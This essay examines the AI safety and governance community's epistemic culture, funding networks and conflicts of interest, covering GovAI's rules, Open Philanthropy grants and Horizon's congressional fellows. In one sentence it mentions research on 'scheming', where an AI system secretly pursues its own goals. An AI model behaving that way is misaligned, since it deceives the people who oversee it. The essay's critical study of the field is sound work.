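In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which it decides what it knows. They looked for these habits in forecasts of AI progress, AI safety research, prize competitions, and the web forums and careers advice that bring people in.

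Their main claim is that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates the future of AI online. The student then takes a job at an AI company, where the community's papers still shape their thinking about safety. Prize competitions might work similarly, because paying newcomers to write about a chosen question gives the organiser both papers and potential recruits. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's ideas with them.

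Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. Some computer science professors had used FTX grants to pay for time off teaching. Ahmed said they saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. According to Princeton CITP, Ahmed had previously worked at the AI Now Institute, so the study comes partly from the rival tradition that the safety community is said to hear too little from.

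The community's own leaders would recognise the loop that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Dafoe thought that most of the value of governance research lay in the people it produced, and GovAI trains such people under its own researchers. Economists also train newcomers to their field, publish their papers and give them jobs, so the loop does not show that the ideas in it are wrong. It becomes dangerous when people inside it cannot hear corrections from outside, which is harder to establish.

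The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work, which Metcalf called "supportive" peer review. The editors thought earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community, and they may be right. But contributors who share a critical outlook are no better placed to notice their common assumptions than safety researchers who share a forum.

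The study received little serious response from the people it described. On one of their forums, the abstract drew three short comments, none about its argument. One reader could not find the main takeaway, and another suggested making abstracts easier to read.

In December 2025 Transformer published a longer and more sympathetic criticism by a journalist named Ford. She argued that AI safety researchers had escaped academia's delays but lost some of its protections. They live and work with one another, raise money from the same few donors and publish for the same readers, so research can cluster around a few ideas and outsiders have less reason to believe it. The essay discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so Ford was criticising a network that pays for the publication. That is some evidence of Transformer's editorial independence, though one critical essay does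 not show how it would treat a more damaging story.

Most of Ford's examples are technical. One is the study of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers had warned that scientists who already fear rogue AI may be too ready to see it in ambiguous behaviour, just as scientists fifty years earlier read too much into the behaviour of apes that had learned signs. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety blamed its popularity partly on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

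Several of Ford's points apply equally to governance. The funders are largely the same, people move between institutes and companies in the same way, and a small group of experts can easily mistake agreement among themselves for evidence. One of Ford's examples is already close to governance. After working at OpenAI, Paul Christiano founded the organisation from which METR grew, then became head of safety at the American government's AI institute. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. None of this implies bad faith, and Ford's sources generally thought people handled such ties honestly. But an outsider may have trouble getting a second opinion from someone without these connections.

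The argument about computing power matters less for governance research. An alignment researcher may need an unreleased model to do the most relevant work, while a governance researcher can study the AI Act from public documents. Governance researchers also face hostile readers. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta $26 million, and lobbyists have good reason to look for weaknesses in proposals that would cost their companies money. This scrutiny is useful but one-sided, because nobody at Meta is paid to notice when an institute has underestimated the case for regulation.

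One reader replied to Ford that the field also explains itself badly when it does try to reach the public, publishing raw technical papers and making abstract appeals to billions of future lives. Governance institutes have less excuse than laboratories, since officials who cannot follow a memo are unlikely to act on it.

### Donors who judge expertise

A donor who funds a new field has to decide who its experts are. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Open Philanthropy came to do this for AI safety. The paper's work on AI draws on 46 interviews conducted between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area and three English cities, plus 15 additional interviews. Apolline Taillandier is based at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

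In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky agreed with many of MIRI's most controversial views but put little trust in his own intuitions because he knew little about AI. He noticed that few of the people who should have known more than he did had endorsed MIRI, and he wanted to see impressive achievements or affiliations.

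By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. After informal conversations with researchers and investors, he concluded that no academic field had expertise in the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy funded both FHI and MIRI in the following years.

Karnofsky may well have been right, because few computer scientists had then studied the subject. But in 2011 an outsider could have checked his reasoning by asking established AI researchers what they thought of MIRI. Once he had decided that no established field was qualified to judge, the donor's own assessment mattered most. Taillandier and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which effective altruists challenge traditional experts and claim their own authority. Their interviewees were often frank about the risk, and one, then at FHI, hoped that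 longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

Karnofsky's argument is weaker than it was in 2016. Governments have their own AI institutes, and many university computer scientists work on safety, so a funder can again ask people outside its circle whether a grantee does good work.

GovAI, for example, has had close ties to its main funder. GovAI's *Conflict of interest* policy states that most of its money up to then had come from Open Philanthropy, whose employee Ajeya Cotra sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy ever asked GovAI to change a finding. A more likely problem is that researchers avoid questions they expect the funder to dislike, such as whether its earlier grants did harm. Outsiders cannot check for this the way they can check board membership, because the avoided projects are never proposed.

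### Dafoe, DeepMind and GovAI's rules

GovAI's best-known conflict of interest arose in 2021, when Dafoe took a job at DeepMind while planning to keep co-leading GovAI. A reader of the announcement pointed out that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price could depend on how governments regulate AI. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when the state should take control of AI companies, and the reader asked how an employee of one could help lead that research.

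GovAI replied that in its work it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet settled its rules on conflicts of interest, but expected people with a clear conflict to stand aside. For example, if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsible they were, Dafoe would have no part in the decision. It also planned a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia. The reader also asked for a lasting ban on company money, since even the hope of a future grant could influence an institute.

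The rules that GovAI then published gave Garfinkel, as director, the final say on most matters. Dafoe chaired the advisory board while leading DeepMind's work on long-term strategy and governance. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest could not take part in the decision, and anyone with a strong one also could not share their opinions on it. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations, though it described this as its current practice rather than a permanent ban.

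Making Dafoe an adviser instead of a co-leader partly met the objection. The rules work for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking, but much less well for choosing a research agenda, because almost everything GovAI studies could affect DeepMind. If Dafoe had stood aside from all of it, he would have had little left to advise on. A junior researcher might also hesitate to criticise DeepMind when the chair of the board works there, even if the chair would not mind.

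There was still a good case for keeping him on the board. He knew the field better than almost anyone, and an institute that refuses all contact with companies will understand them poorly. GovAI's researchers criticised company safety policies in 2025, but he had left the board the year before, so a critic could reply that this proves little about the institute's independence while he was chair.

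The ban on company money doesn't cover gifts from company employees, and this gap matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to GovAI is an individual donor, not a for-profit organisation, yet the donor's fortune depends on Anthropic's success. Opponents of AI regulation are already making this argument about other groups. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the groups' independence because their backers were allies of Anthropic. An institute that takes such gifts could limit the share of its income from any one company's employees and publish the figure.

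### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles* lists Brendan Bordelon as the reporter. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was developing plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

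Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now. They also thought the fellows might favour companies with ties to the funder, Open Philanthropy, which had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places the fellows. He replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, even when it housed the project before Horizon became a separate organisation. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that the fellows and their host offices decided what to work on, and that Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are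 quite critical of those companies.

Outsiders have to take Horizon's word for most of this reply, because they cannot see which donors it has turned away or whether an applicant who doubts long-term risks is as likely to be selected. They can check some of its funding. Horizon wanted Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several, and named two family foundations as other supporters. But Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

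The later reporting also describes the fellows' work in more detail. One supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks had a fellow when his office helped write letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, and his office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

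Stretton's description of the fellows as the industry's staffers fits this evidence poorly, because restricting chip sales costs Nvidia money. More plausibly, the fellows advanced a policy their funder's circle liked. But many national security conservatives want the same controls, and Banks could have reached his position without help. Horizon had also placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI.

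Other nonprofits have long done much the same thing. TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, and its founder modelled it on a health policy fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One TechCongress fellow found that power in Congress depends more on leadership posts, committee seats and length of service than on good ideas. Fellows lack that standing and have influence mainly because busy legislators have nobody else to ask.

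Congress could reduce this dependence by hiring more experts of its own. Until the 1990s it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and an equivalent today would cost about $100 million, according to one estimate in Transformer. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks private fellowships do some good, but asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire experts itself.

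Fellowship programmes also depend on governments, since fellows can only work in offices that are willing to take them. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 several officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon's technology chief called its ideology "dangerous". In 2023 critics had feared that the movement's fellows would protect AI companies from regulation, whereas these officials accused the movement of trying to hold American AI back. An institute that shares the movement's donors can lose access to an agency under either suspicion, however good its research. It might be tempted to keep its access by avoiding findings that the administration dislikes, which would be worse than losing access.

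### What outsiders can check

Each safeguard below deals with only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of donors and outside jobs | Readers mistaking an interested party for a neutral one | Names, if the institute publishes them; amounts only sometimes |
| Standing aside from decisions | A conflicted person deciding a particular question | The rule, but seldom whether anyone followed it |
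| A mixed board | One employer or donor controlling the institute | Members and their jobs |
| Refusing company money | Direct payment by a company under study | Large gifts, from accounts and donor lists; employees' gifts much less easily |
| External review | Errors and weak arguments, whatever caused them | Everything, if the institute publishes the reviews |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and institutes often stop there. Fung and Thompson warn that it is often insufficient, according to a summary by Harvard's Ash Center. People may not notice the disclosed information, and those who have to disclose a conflict may hide it better. GovAI names its large donors, but it also had several anonymous donors in 2024, so readers could not rule out that one of them worked for an AI company.

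Fung and Thompson also warn against rules that are too strict. They mention an education economist whom officials barred from work on student loans because she had one herself, as tens of millions of Americans do. A governance institute that excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company or taken Coefficient Giving's money would have few experts left.

*Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), from Britain's National Audit Office, offers a more practical standard. Its framework for public bodies includes a named person responsible for conflicts and a role for audit committees. It also covers declaring interests that staff do not themselves regard as a conflict. Such declarations matter because Dafoe or Cotra might sincerely have seen no conflict in a project where an outsider would see one at once.

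GovAI's published rules do not meet this standard, partly because they are out of date. They still describe Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisers, although both arrangements ended in 2024. They name only the director and the boards as responsible for conflicts. GovAI may well have better internal rules, but a reader can't tell which rules its present board follows.

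External review deserves more of an institute's money than it seems to get. The other safeguards help readers judge a researcher's motives, but a good reviewer can show that a conclusion is wrong even when the motives are excellent. One per cent of GovAI's 2025 spending, about $119,000, would have paid for 23 detailed reviews at $5,000 each by economists, lawyers or AI ethics researchers with no ties to its funders. If GovAI published such reviews alongside its replies, readers would not need to take its independence on trust.
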